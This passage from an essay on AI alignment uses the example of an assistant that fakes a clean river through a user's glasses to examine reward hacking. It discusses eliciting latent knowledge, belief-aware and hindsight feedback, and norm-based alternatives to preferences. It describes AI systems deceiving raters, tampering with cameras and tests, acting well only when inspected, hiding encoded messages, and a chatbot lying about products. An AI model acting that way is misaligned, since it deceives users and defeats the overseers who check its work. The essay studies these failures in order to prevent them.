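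Before she first puts on the glasses, she could also write down what she wants. The record might say that the river should be clean enough for children to swim in, as judged by a laboratory she chooses. If she leaves it with a friend, the assistant can't revise it. But unlike her memory, the record will also preserve standards she has since abandoned, so a rule that always enforced it would produce the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe.

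The record is more useful as a reason to investigate. If she now says she doesn't care about the river, the friend can show her the old note, take her there without the glasses and ask what changed. She might describe a conversation about hospitals that changed her mind, and give reasons she can still defend to someone who disagrees. Or she might say the water has always looked fine, which would suggest that the glasses influenced her view.

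## Filtered perception that people choose

People often ask for a filtered picture of the world and are glad to have it, unlike the woman by the river, who never agreed to the doctored view. They install ad blockers, wear noise-cancelling headphones, hide spoilers, and use content warnings to skip scenes. Some patients ask their doctors not to tell them how long they have to live. If every gap between the world and a person's picture of it were a failure, an assistant would be failing people whenever it helped them filter what they had asked to filter.

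The best defence of such filters starts from preference satisfaction. A passenger who puts on headphones wants to experience quiet, and she does, even though a child two rows behind is still crying. A developer who refused to make the headphones because they misrepresent the carriage would frustrate that preference to protect a preference for accurate perception that she doesn't have. Nobody can attend to everything, so something will always select what a person notices, and it may as well be a tool she chose.

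Information can also do harm. The standard result that more information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off assumes that information affects her only through her decisions. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a review of research in economics and psychology, argues that beliefs also please and hurt people directly, and that this is a legitimate part of their welfare. Ignorance can even help people work. In one experiment the review describes, participants did tedious tasks for either €1 or 10 cents per task and could choose whether to learn their rate first. About 32% chose not to. They worked as well as people who knew they had the high rate, and better than people who knew they had the low one.

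### When people want not to know

Golman and colleagues say that a person actively avoids information only if she knows it is available and would turn it down even if it were free. By this definition, the woman by the river isn't avoiding the real water reports, because she doesn't know that the assistant is withholding them. People who do avoid information will sometimes pay to avoid it. In one study, 5% of participants would give up $10 rather than learn whether they had the milder of two herpes viruses, and 16% would do so for the more serious one.

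Some wishes to avoid information last. Investors who checked their accounts mainly when the market was rising in 2007 tended to do the same in 2008, when conditions were very different. In a study described in The Psychologist, people who rated the same scenarios twice, four weeks apart, gave similar answers about what they would rather not know. *Measuring Information Preferences* (Ho, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2019) suggests that people may differ in their desire for information much as they differ in their attitudes to risk.

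Whether people want to know something depends partly on what they could do with the answer. Golman and colleagues cite an experiment on genetic testing in which 33–47% of people wanted a test when the condition had no treatment, and 80–93% wanted it when a treatment existed. So a patient's request to hear nothing about an incurable disease is weak evidence of what she would want if a cure were found. Other people only want to delay finding out. AFTAU's *TAU study*, a university notice about a February 2026 paper by Yaniv Shani and Marcel Zeelenberg, gives the example of people who put off checking medical results until after a holiday.

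It is harder to say when people later regret not knowing, because much of the research measures the regret they expect. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, in *Cassandra's Regret*, base their theory of deliberate ignorance on this expected regret. In their theory, people avoid learning about a future death or divorce because it would be painful, and avoid learning a baby's sex because it would spoil the surprise. *Predictors of Information Avoidance* reports two studies in which people who avoided information expected less regret from avoiding it, and more from seeking it, than people who sought it. These expectations can be wrong. According to Golman and colleagues, people often misjudge how information will affect their anxiety, and knowing the worst is often easier than suspecting it.

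They also describe a study of patients after bowel surgery. Those whose operation was irreversible were about as happy as the general population within six months, while those who might have it reversed grew steadily unhappier. These patients hadn't avoided any information, but the result suggests that uncertainty can stop people from adapting.

Regret seems most likely when delay removes an option. Women whose breast cancer symptoms were getting worse waited longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms were stable or fading. People who decline to learn something can usually learn it later, but they can't choose to forget it once they know. This is a good reason to let them put off learning the end of a film or the name of an untreatable disease, but a much weaker one when treatment has a deadline.

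### What glasses can add and remove

*Augmented reality* (AR) adds digital content to a person's view of her surroundings. *Augmenting People, Places & Media* (O'Hagan, Gugenheimer and colleagues, 2023) discusses systems that could warn a shopper about allergens, show other sources beside a newspaper article, or signal that a stranger has a hidden disability. *Diminished reality* removes things from view, such as a billboard. A system can do both at once, as when Pepsi covers a Coca-Cola advert with its own.

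Strecker and colleagues use the term *personalised reality* for a physical, virtual or mixed reality that a system has modified based on someone's personal data. Two people with the same glasses could stand on the same street corner and see different things, perhaps without realising it. The researchers want people to enter and leave such filters knowingly, and to be able to return to an earlier view after trying a new one.

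In *Connecting Personalized Realities* (2026), Strecker-Bischoff, Bekavac and colleagues consider a society in which most people get information and deal with each other through systems that filter what they perceive. They argue that some things should reach everyone whatever their settings, including emergency exits, hazard warnings and basic facts about public events. They also ask whether users will be able to inspect and override their filters.

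The paper's survey of products suggests that consumer glasses in 2026 mostly add to what wearers perceive. Meta's Ray-Ban glasses let the wearer talk to an AI, and others, such as the Xreal One Pro, also display virtual content. Some models are now about the size of prescription glasses. Apple's AirPods and Google Translate can translate speech live between a limited set of languages. The paper's examples of glasses that suppress street adverts or change how passers-by look come from research and speculation about the future.

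Part of the reason is that a transparent lens can add light to a scene more easily than it can block light from one object. An AI could therefore use ordinary-looking glasses to tell the woman that the river is clean, but probably couldn't use them to make it look clean convincingly. A closed headset or a phone could come closer to doing so, because its user sees a camera image that software can edit.

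### Proposed rights over perception

O'Hagan and colleagues argue that existing human rights don't fully cover these possibilities, and propose new *perceptual rights*. *Perceptual autonomy* concerns who may mediate what a person perceives. People exercise it when they use an ad blocker, and the doctored river violates it. *Perceptual agency* concerns which parts of the world, including other people, someone may alter. They also want to protect *cognitive autonomy* (freedom from manipulation) and *perceptual integrity* (the trust people place in what they perceive).

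These rights can conflict. Suppose a woman at a football match wears a virtual rainbow to show support for gay and transgender people, and a man in the crowd sets his glasses to delete it. His control over what he sees takes away part of how she presents herself. O'Hagan and colleagues suggest that devices may have to treat some virtual content as if it were real, which would mean forcing people to see it. They acknowledge the objection that courts could apply existing rights to the new technology, and reply that legislation comes slowly and tends to punish harm after it has happened. They leave others to agree on what the new rights should be.

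*When Filters Escape the Smartphone* (Bonner, Mathis and colleagues, 2023) used virtual reality to show 24 people living in the UK how another person would look through 18 filters, from a name badge to a cartoon head. Fourteen participants thought it acceptable for people to filter their own appearance but not someone else's. Six said it made no difference who applied the filter, some of them because all filtering made them uncomfortable. Nineteen worried about discrimination. The sample was small, mostly young and two-thirds male, so it is a weak guide to public opinion, but it suggests that people see filtering a stranger's face differently from filtering an advert.

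### How a filter can change conduct

People who filter how they see others may also treat them differently, perhaps without noticing. *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions* (Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by blurring faces. In the Dictator Game, participants split $2 between themselves and a new partner each round. In the Charity Game, they split $2 between a partner and the World Food Programme. One round of each game counted for real money. Participants saw photographs of their partners in the first two studies and spoke to them by video for 30 seconds in the third.

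| Study | People recruited | Who saw blurred faces | Change in money given to a blurred partner | Change in money given to charity when the partner was blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, photographs | 208 | Half the participants, in every round | −$0.14 | No clear difference |
| 2, photographs | 211 | Everyone, in some rounds | −$0.29 | +$0.20 |
| 3, video calls | 200 | Everyone, in some rounds | −$0.17 | −$0.23 |

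In the Dictator Game, where participants chose how much money to give a partner, blurring increased selfishness by about 15% across the three studies. The Charity Game tested a more attractive use of the filter, helping people decide impartially, as a screen does in orchestra auditions. The results were mixed, and Köbis and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation.

The Dictator Game result is fairly solid for small sums between strangers. In the second and third studies, participants who saw both kinds of face may have guessed what the researchers were testing, but this can't explain the result of the first study, where each person saw only one kind. The researchers assigned the blur, so the experiments don't show how people behave when they choose a filter themselves. The researchers also didn't report whether participants noticed the blur's effect on them.

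An older experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, which Golman and colleagues review, did let people choose whether to look. Each participant picked a payoff of 6 or 5 for himself. His choice also gave another person either 1 or 5, but he couldn't see which option was better for her unless he pressed a button. Looking was free and private, yet only 56% looked, and more people took the selfish option than when the experimenters showed them all the payoffs. Some people apparently prefer not to know so that they can be selfish with an easier conscience, and a face filter might appeal to them for the same reason.

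### What separates an ad blocker from a faked river

We can find the difference by turning an ad blocker into the woman's glasses one step at a time. First, the blocker hides its presence. Next, it comes with her phone without her having requested it. Then it loses its off switch. After that it starts to fill the empty spaces with false reports of clean water. Finally, it hides a sewage warning that she would have passed on to the children's parents. Each step gives her or someone else a new complaint, which suggests five conditions for an acceptable filter:

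1. The user knows that the filter is there and roughly what it does.
2. She asked for it.
3. She can lift it.
4. It doesn't mislead her about anything she still cares about.
5. It doesn't harm other people.

The doctored river fails all of them. A well-meaning assistant that silently shortens a list to help its user fails at least the first two, though it could fix that by telling her and asking whether she minds. Even an ad blocker may fail the fifth, because websites lose income. If ad blocking is still acceptable, "harm" must mean a loss that the user has some duty to prevent, and people disagree about whether readers owe websites their attention.

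**Knowing about the filter.** Suppose a widower in the early stages of dementia asks his assistant not to remind him that his wife has died, because he grieves afresh each time. Two years later he has forgotten the request, and if the assistant explains it, he forgets the explanation by the next day. To keep him informed about the filter, the assistant would have to tell him every day that his wife has died. It seems better to respect his earlier request, provided that someone else, such as his daughter, knows about the filter and can lift it. She isn't a perfect substitute for him, since she may want to keep the filter partly for her own sake, because it makes her evenings quieter.

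His request also doesn't justify every way of carrying it out. If he asks where his wife is and the assistant says she has gone to the shops, he may put on his coat and go out to meet her. He still cares where she is, so the answer fails the fourth condition. The assistant could instead talk with him about her or call his daughter. If he asks outright whether his wife is dead, his earlier wish conflicts with his present one, and the conditions don't settle which should count.

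Children can't give informed consent to a filter, yet few people object when a parent turns off a violent film. Strecker and colleagues imagine parents who go further, using a child's headset to suppress fear and sadness and to obscure people who conflict with the parents' beliefs. A parent can reasonably ask on a child's behalf for a filter that loosens as the child grows. Hiding everyone who disagrees with the parents is worse, because it removes what the child would later need to judge the filter. An adult's request for a filter can also be doubtful if the assistant first filled their feed with alarming news and then offered to remove it.

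Some people would rather not be able to lift a filter they have chosen. *Temptation to Consume Information* (Roy-Chowdhury, 2023) reports an experiment in which participants could claim a $4 bonus that might reduce a donation to charity. They learned that they might get the chance a day later to find out whether it had. The information had no practical use, because they could no longer change their decision. Participants ranked three arrangements for the next day: not seeing the information, having a choice, and having to see it. Almost half gave rankings that implied they were tempted by information they didn't want and would rather not have the choice. People who were willing to pay more to avoid being offered the information also found it harder to turn down when the offer came.

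A filter is worse for such people if they can lift it at any moment. A day's delay, or a friend who holds the password, would preserve their long-run control without the constant temptation. Telling them what the filter is doing can also make it less effective, since Roy-Chowdhury found that an unfavourable hint reduced people's resolve to avoid the rest of the information. A label such as "two messages from your former husband hidden" might have the same effect. It would be safer to explain the filter fully when they set it up and keep later reminders vague.

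**Not being misled.** Huntington's disease is an inherited, fatal brain disease, and many people who know they are at risk refuse the test. Golman and colleagues cite evidence that these people make much the same life decisions as people who have tested negative, and quite different ones from people who have tested positive. Nobody has lied to them, and they know they haven't had the test, but they seem to treat the missing answer as good news.

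A filter that hides news about Huntington's from such a person leaves a gap, as an ad blocker does, and she can remember that something is missing. The doctored display fills the gap with blue water. Leaving a gap is more honest, but hope could still lead her to a false belief about what is missing. Respecting her choice still seems right, because the disease is hers and she knows what she has declined to learn. The case is harder if she is deciding whether to have children, who could inherit the disease.

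People can also choose something close to a faked river. Golman and colleagues describe a programme to reduce pollution in Chesapeake Bay that relied on a computer model to judge its success. The model showed the water getting steadily better, while samples from the bay showed no discernible change. Little money or attention went to the field measurements that could have exposed the problem. The people running the programme knew about the model, had asked for it and could have checked it against the water. The model therefore met the first three conditions but still gave a misleading picture of the water quality that the programme was supposed to improve.

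**Not harming others.** O'Hagan and colleagues mention a worry that glasses meant to beautify a city could lead to the "removal of poverty from sight". A commuter might set her glasses to replace people sleeping in doorways with an empty pavement. She asked for the filter, can turn it off, and knows that the city has homeless people. If she doesn't care how they are, the filter also doesn't mislead her about anything she cares about. Only the fifth condition gives a reason to object to the filter.

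She might reply that she harms nobody, since prosperous people already avoid poor neighbourhoods, she isn't obliged to give money to strangers, and she could walk to work staring at her phone. But someone looking at a phone may still notice a man who has collapsed, whereas her glasses would show her an empty doorway. The face-blurring experiments also suggest that she would be less generous to people whose faces are hidden from her, although nobody has tested the effect of removing people altogether.

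A more limited filter could let a person reappear when he called out or lay dangerously still, if the glasses could reliably recognise an emergency. That would deal with the worst cases, but it wouldn't bring back the everyday discomfort that leads some passers-by to give money or ask the council for more hostels. She may have bought the filter to avoid that discomfort.

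## Aiming at the state of the world

Unlike the commuter, who asked for a view of empty doorways and got it, the woman by the river asked for clean water. The most direct remedy is to reward her assistant for the condition of the water, regardless of how it looks to her. The assistant would then gain nothing by recolouring her display. But a developer would first have to define a clean river in terms the system can use, and then find a way to check the river that doesn't depend on what the assistant shows people.

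### What "clean" refers to

The alignment researcher John Wentworth described the difficulty of defining such a goal in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People care about things they infer, such as trees and other people's happiness, and very little about the raw data that reach their senses. Wentworth calls the inferred things *latent variables*. He models a person as an ideal decision-maker who picks the action with the highest expected value:

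E[u(X)]

X stands for the latent variables in the woman's own picture of the world, and u for how much she values each state they could be in. She has to act on her expectation of u(X) because she never observes X directly, but she wants u(X) itself to be high. An assistant that raised only her expectation would do what the glasses do.

But X is part of her picture of the world and may not correspond to anything outside it. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy and wouldn't be content with merely believing they are. If there are no ghosts, nothing an AI could do would count as success.

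Rivers exist, but "clean" can still cause a milder form of the problem. Suppose the woman thinks of clean water as clear, odourless and safe to swim in, and has always assumed that these properties go together. Clear water can contain a solvent, and water stained brown by peat can be harmless. When water has only some of the properties, her concept doesn't determine which of them she wanted. If the assistant plans with her picture of the world, its plans will fail wherever her picture is wrong. If it uses its own model, which might contain the concentrations of three hundred compounds but no variable called "clean", it has to find whatever corresponds to "clean", and there may be several candidates.

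Wentworth doesn't think this is hopeless. Even an alien with a very different picture of the world could notice that it can learn about other trees by examining one, so the concept of a tree picks out a real pattern. He worries more about the obvious ways of asking people what they want. If an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them, she may not notice that a genocide is taking place in one of them. She will rank a world low if its pictures include news reports of mass graves, and the AI may conclude that she wants mass killings kept out of the news. If the AI asks her to rank its actions instead, she has to predict their effects, and someone who lived before modern science couldn't have done that for a plan involving genetic engineering.

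If the reward is still the woman's thumbs-up, an assistant can earn it with the filter even if it understands perfectly what she means by "clean". A language model could probably list the borderline cases better than she could, and ask her about the solvent and the peat. This helps a good deal with finding the right variable, but it doesn't make the reward depend on that variable.

Asking people also helps when a concept they care about turns out to refer to nothing real, because they have some practice at adjusting to this. Someone who stops believing in ghosts may stop caring about them, or may decide that what mattered was tending the graves. He has preferences about how to make that change, so an assistant could ask him instead of deciding for him what should replace the ghosts.

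### The diamond and the camera

After defining "clean", the developer has to find out whether the river meets the definition. The assistant may be the best source, since it filters the view and has information about what the contractor did, so the developer could try asking it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is hard to train an AI to answer honestly.

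In their example, an AI guards a diamond that sits on a pedestal in front of a camera. A model called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show, and a planning program looks for actions that lead to footage of the diamond in place. Some plans keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The footage is the same, but the predictor may have to represent the theft internally to forecast it correctly.

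The developer therefore trains another model, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions about the diamond. People supply the correct answers when they are confident of them. But two different kinds of reporter would fit those answers. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor's state represents, while a *human simulator* reports what a person watching the footage would conclude.

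| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief took it and faked the picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

The reporters disagree only in the last case, where people can't supply the right answer because the picture has fooled them too, so more examples of the first two kinds don't help tell the reporters apart. If the woman asks a human simulator whether her river is clean, it will say yes, because that is what she would conclude from looking through the glasses.

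The Alignment Research Center's announcement of this work, *ARC's first technical report* (2021), described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. This is close to Wentworth's problem, since the reporter has to find whatever in the predictor corresponds to "diamond".

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a competition for solutions that the centre ran in early 2022. The centre received 197 proposals and gave 56 of them a total of $274,000, but it found counterexamples to all the main families of ideas. One proposal uses the example of a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody watching can see it go up. The direct translator gives nearly the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, because nearly the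 same thing happened, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". A developer might therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's state has hardly changed.

The counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely alters such a state but completely changes its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also change abruptly. Another idea was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, since true answers should be useful. But the reporter could encode information for the second AI, for example in its choice of wording, while still giving people false answers.

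These counterexamples show that a dishonest reporter could score well, which is much weaker than showing that training would produce one. The centre rejected the proposals because it wanted a method that works even in the worst case. A developer who would accept a method that usually works might still learn something from them.

### Asking models what they know

Recent experiments with language models are more encouraging, though they test easier versions of the problem. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The best techniques for exposing the secret involved writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting the model continue.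 The researchers could check every answer because they had planted the secrets, but nobody could check an answer this way if it concerned a fact that only the model represents.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimated what models believe from a large number of their responses, then tested how much a single question about probability reveals. For the best models, that single answer gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full estimate. Weak models did considerably worse. So capable models seem to give a fair summary of the beliefs behind their other answers. But this doesn't rule out a human simulator, a model that always works out what a person would conclude, because its answers could be just as consistent.

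*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a way to draw out knowledge that no evaluator can check. During training, the developer tells the model how good the oversight of each answer is. When the model is deployed, the developer tells it that its evaluator is ideal, hoping it will extend the pattern from good oversight to perfect oversight. The model might instead extend the pattern to what a very well-equipped person would conclude. It would then be a better human simulator, but it would still fail wherever that person could be fooled.

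The general problem remains open, and some researchers doubt it can be solved, as the title of *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) suggests. A working method would stop an assistant from earning approval through false appearances, as long as the assistant represents the truth somewhere and someone thinks to ask for it.

### Correcting for what the rater believed

A developer could also keep the ratings but interpret them differently during training. Lang and colleagues asked what happens if the developer knows exactly what the rater believes after each thing she might see, instead of assuming that she saw everything.

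For each possible observation, her choices then reveal the apparent return, which is the average of the true returns weighted by her beliefs. This gives the developer one equation per observation. Because the developer knows the weights, they can solve for the true returns if there are enough equations. But when several courses of events look alike, there may be more unknowns than equations.

Their Theorem 5.2 describes exactly what remains unknown. If G gives the true returns, then other returns G̃ fit all of her feedback if and only if

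G̃ = G + G′ + c

Here c is a constant that the developer can ignore. G′ is any change to the returns that meets two conditions. Whatever she sees, the change must average to zero under her beliefs. It must also be possible to produce by changing the rewards of individual states, because a return is a sum of such rewards. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such changes the *ambiguity*. Infinite feedback doesn't shrink this set, because she would give the same answers with or without any of these changes.

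The river example shows how serious this can be. As before, when the woman sees a clean river, she thinks there is an 80% chance that it was really cleaned up, and when she sees a dirty one, she concludes that the assistant did nothing. Each column below is a set of values that fits her ratings perfectly.

| | Her true values | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor succeeds | 6 | 5 | 6 |
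| The contractor fails | −4 | −4 | −20 |
| The assistant filters her view | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| The assistant does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What she expects on seeing a clean river | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| What she expects on seeing a dirty river | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best policy by these values | Pay the contractor | Filter her view | Do nothing |

A real clean-up and a filtered view always look alike to her, so her ratings determine only the weighted average of the two outcomes' values. They give no information about the value of a failed clean-up, because she never considers that possibility. Even a developer who knows her beliefs perfectly can't tell from her ratings which of the three policies she would want.

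Ratings of other events can sometimes supply the missing information. In the NumPy example, the rater can't tell a silent installation from an agent that stopped after Python, yet her feedback determines both values. She can recognise a visible NumPy failure after Python, a visible failure without Python, and an agent that did nothing. Subtracting the second value from the first and adding the third gives the value of stopping after Python. The average then gives the value of the silent installation.

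Something similar might work for the river. The developer could let the woman watch a filter being switched on and a clean-up failing, and have her rate both. If she values the filter at −1, then 4.6 = 0.8 × (value of a clean-up) − 0.2, so a successful clean-up must be worth 6. But this assumes she minds an open filter exactly as much as a secret one. If she objects partly to the secrecy, her rating of the filter she watched being switched on won't reflect that.

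Lang and colleagues tested belief-aware learning on a simulated rater in four small settings:

| Setting | Ordinary RLHF | Belief-aware learning | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA has a 50% chance of installing; the rater gives a 50% chance that a silent log hides a failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Try, and log errors |
| CUDA has a 10% chance; the rater gives a 90% chance that a silent log hides a failure | Tries, and logs errors | Stops after the drivers | Stop after the drivers |
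| NumPy, with a rater who trusts a silent log | Skips NumPy | Installs NumPy quietly | Install NumPy quietly |
| NumPy, with a rater who distrusts a silent log | Fills the log with detail | Installs NumPy quietly | Install NumPy quietly |

Belief-aware learning found the best policy in three of the four settings, and ordinary RLHF found it in none. Belief-aware learning failed in the first setting because a successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the learner can overvalue success with the messages suppressed. The same ambiguity was present in the second setting, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result there to luck. Only the two NumPy settings are therefore evidence that the method works when the theory predicts it should.

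No developer knows a real rater's beliefs this precisely. Lang and colleagues prove that where there is no ambiguity, small errors about her beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. In the river example with the open demonstration, a developer who put the rater's trust at 70% or 90% instead of 80% would value a clean-up at 7.0 or 5.2, and would still hire the contractor. Where ambiguity remains, returns that fit the feedback perfectly can lead to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF would, as one of their examples shows. They also point out that people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex situation. It may be more practical to model what someone expects of the few features she cares about.

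The method removes the reward for exploiting a rater's mistakes, as long as the developer knows those mistakes. It fails if the assistant changes the rater's beliefs after the developer has measured them.

### Asking after the outcome

Another approach is to ask people for feedback after they know how things turned out. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, does this with simulated outcomes.

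In the main experiments, a chatbot advised a shopper who had a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. Only the chatbot could see the features of the three products. The shopper bought one or none. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product.

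A larger language model played the shopper and judged the chatbots, so no human feedback went into the training. In one condition it judged the conversation immediately, and in the other it first learned whether the purchase met the requirement. With one training method, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback had an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average true score of −0.71. Training on hindsight feedback instead lowered the rating to 0.41 and raised the true score to 0.18. In one example where none of the televisions had 8K resolution, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two did, while the other told the shopper that none did.

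Liang and colleagues then tried both kinds of chatbot on 200 people recruited online:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The study used ten shopping scenarios with prewritten replies, and each purchase had a simple right answer, so it provides little evidence about advice on careers or marriages.

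The method works because the model that predicts the outcome isn't given the conversation, so the chatbot can't influence the simulated outcome by what it tells the customer. The predictions don't have to be very good. When the researchers used the chatbot's own, weaker model to simulate outcomes, the true score was 0.12, still far above −0.71.

But hindsight helps only if the rater eventually learns the truth. A buyer can find out a television's resolution after taking it home, but if a developer asks the woman about her river after ten years, she will still be looking at it through the glasses. Liang and colleagues prove that feedback approaches the ideal as raters see more of what follows, but the proof limits only the error from stopping too early. If rewards vary by at most one point per step and each step counts for 10% less than the last, that error could be as large as 3.1 points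 after ten steps but is under 0.05 after fifty. Waiting doesn't reduce the error from events that the rater sees wrongly throughout. To help with those, a simulation would have to show her the sewage, not just what her glasses would display.

The assistant may also have changed the person's preferences by the time they give feedback, so hindsight feedback has the same weakness as any objective based on a person's final preferences.

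### Checking a few cases thoroughly

Full information is hard to obtain, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few well-informed evaluations with many that are easier to collect. In the river example, filtering scores 4.6 on the woman's ratings and paying the contractor scores 2.76, while well-informed evaluations would give their true values of −1 and 2. If the developer averages all the evaluations, paying the contractor scores higher only when at least 38% of them are well informed.

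Penalties greatly reduce the amount of checking needed. If the assistant loses another 100 points each time a filter is discovered, checking fewer than 2% of cases is enough to deter filtering. Ticket inspections on trains work the same way, and they depend on passengers not knowing when the inspector will come. An assistant that could recognise an inspection would show the real river during inspections and the blue one at all other times. This is a realistic worry, given how well Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot learned to pick out gameable users.

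### A test the assistant can't influence

The simplest way to find out about the water is to test it. A laboratory that the woman chooses could take its own samples and send the results directly to her and to the developer. The glasses make no difference to the test because it doesn't depend on anyone's eyesight.

The test doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose the assistant earns 10 points for a result of "clean", minus what it spends, and the test is right 90% of the time whether the river is clean or dirty. If the assistant pays the contractor, the result is "clean" 58% of the time, for an average score of 1.8. Doing nothing averages 1, because 10% of tests wrongly pass a dirty river. Filtering averages 0, because it costs 1 and has no effect on the test, so it is worse than doing nothing however many mistakes the test makes. But if the test is right less than about 83% of the time,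 doing nothing scores better than hiring the contractor, and the developer would have to correct for the known error rate.

All of this depends on the assistant having no influence over the test. The camera guarding the diamond was also meant as a measurement, and it failed because the system's plans could include tampering with it. Adding a second camera helps only if the thief can't fake both pictures. The more an assistant can do, the more instruments it can tamper with. If it handles the woman's payments and messages, it might choose the laboratory, or learn the sampling dates and ask the factory to hold back its sewage on those days.

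The assistant could also improve the result honestly without helping the children. If the laboratory always samples beside the bridge, a contractor could clean only that stretch for a fraction of the price, and the water there really would be clean, but the children swim further down. Sampling at random places and times makes this harder. Testing for more substances also helps, though a laboratory finds only what it tests for. Water that contains a solvent can pass a test for bacteria, which is an example of the gap Wentworth described between "clean" and its measurable parts.

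Many other preferences can't be checked with a laboratory test. If a man wants his friends to like him, for example, there is no sample to test, and asking them in secret would be a poor way to treat them.

Even for the river, somebody has to choose the limit that separates clean from dirty, and testing the water doesn't stop an assistant from changing people's minds about that limit. Over a few months of conversation, the assistant could persuade the woman that twice as many bacteria would be acceptable. The river would then pass the test, and the report would be accurate, even though the water hadn't changed.

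## Norms and limits in place of preferences

A laboratory test can't stop an assistant from talking the woman into accepting dirtier water, because she still decides how clean the water must be. One response is to stop treating people's preferences as the goal and hold the assistant to standards of conduct instead. A more modest response is to keep her preferences as the goal but forbid some ways of satisfying them.

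### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue for the first response. They call the dominant approach *preferentist* and describe it with four theses:

1. People act roughly so as to get what they prefer, and a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, can represent their preferences.
2. A rational agent maximises expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
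3. An AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences as far as it can.
4. An AI system is aligned with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

They answer the claim about how people act by pointing out that people make systematic errors as well as random slips. Preferences also have gaps. Someone may have to choose between a democracy where she risks poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. She may prefer neither, yet not regard them as equally good, and a single number for each option can't express that. People also base their preferences on reasons, which a ranking leaves out. The woman ranks a clean river above a dirty one because of the children and the fish. If a chemical would make the water safe for the children but kill the fish, the assistant can't work out what to do from her ranking, but if it knew her reasons,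 it could at least see that there is something to ask her about.

The usual argument for maximising expected utility is that an agent with gaps in its preferences could be led through a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that it can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. They also describe a danger in maximising. Suppose an assistant's reward R depends on the state of the world, s, and on the task the user has set, c, and that it maximises the total over time:

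U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

An assistant that compares outcomes across different tasks has a reason to steer a user towards tasks that score well, such as writing poems about a river instead of cleaning it. It would not have this reason if it ranked outcomes only within each task and treated different tasks as incomparable. Nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into large systems.

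The objection to satisfying one person's preferences is that they change over time, vary with context and depend on other people, so it is often unclear which ones to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the ratings used in RLHF are seldom preferences in this sense. A rater who picks the better of two answers about divorce law is judging which is more helpful or accurate, and may have no personal interest in the subject. They interpret RLHF as already training systems to meet a standard for a role, although developers describe it as satisfying preferences.

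A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 supports combining everyone's preferences. If the people and the AI system all maximise expected utility and share the same beliefs, and the system prefers any option that everyone prefers, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. But the theorem doesn't fix the weights, so someone still has to decide how a factory worker's wages compare with a child's swim, and utility theory can't settle that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that any developer has an incentive to build an impartial maximiser, and fear that building one would concentrate power.

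The faked river fails by the preferentist's own standard, so little of this critique is needed to condemn it. The critique matters more once the assistant has changed what she wants, because a preferentist then has to say which of her preferences count.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose holding each AI system to norms that suit its job. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would. Such an assistant admits when it is unsure what its user wants. When her options are hard to compare, it helps her understand them without pretending to know which is best. It lets her values change through reflection or experience but doesn't manipulate them, and it may refuse to harm other people for her. It still has to learn her preferences, but they don't determine how it may treat her.

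The people a system affects should negotiate these norms, in the spirit of *contractualism*, the view that principles get their authority from agreement among people who treat each other fairly. The woman, the factory owner and the parents of the swimmers may never agree on how clean the river should be. They might still agree that an assistant must pass on laboratory reports unaltered. The owner may wish that nobody read the reports, but he would find it hard to justify that wish to the parents.

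If people can't agree in practice, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms those people would hypothetically agree to, or letting each person run a separate system where doing so hardly affects anyone else. But somebody has to work out what people would hypothetically accept, which raises the same difficulties as predicting what one person would want on reflection.

### What alignment researchers mean by values

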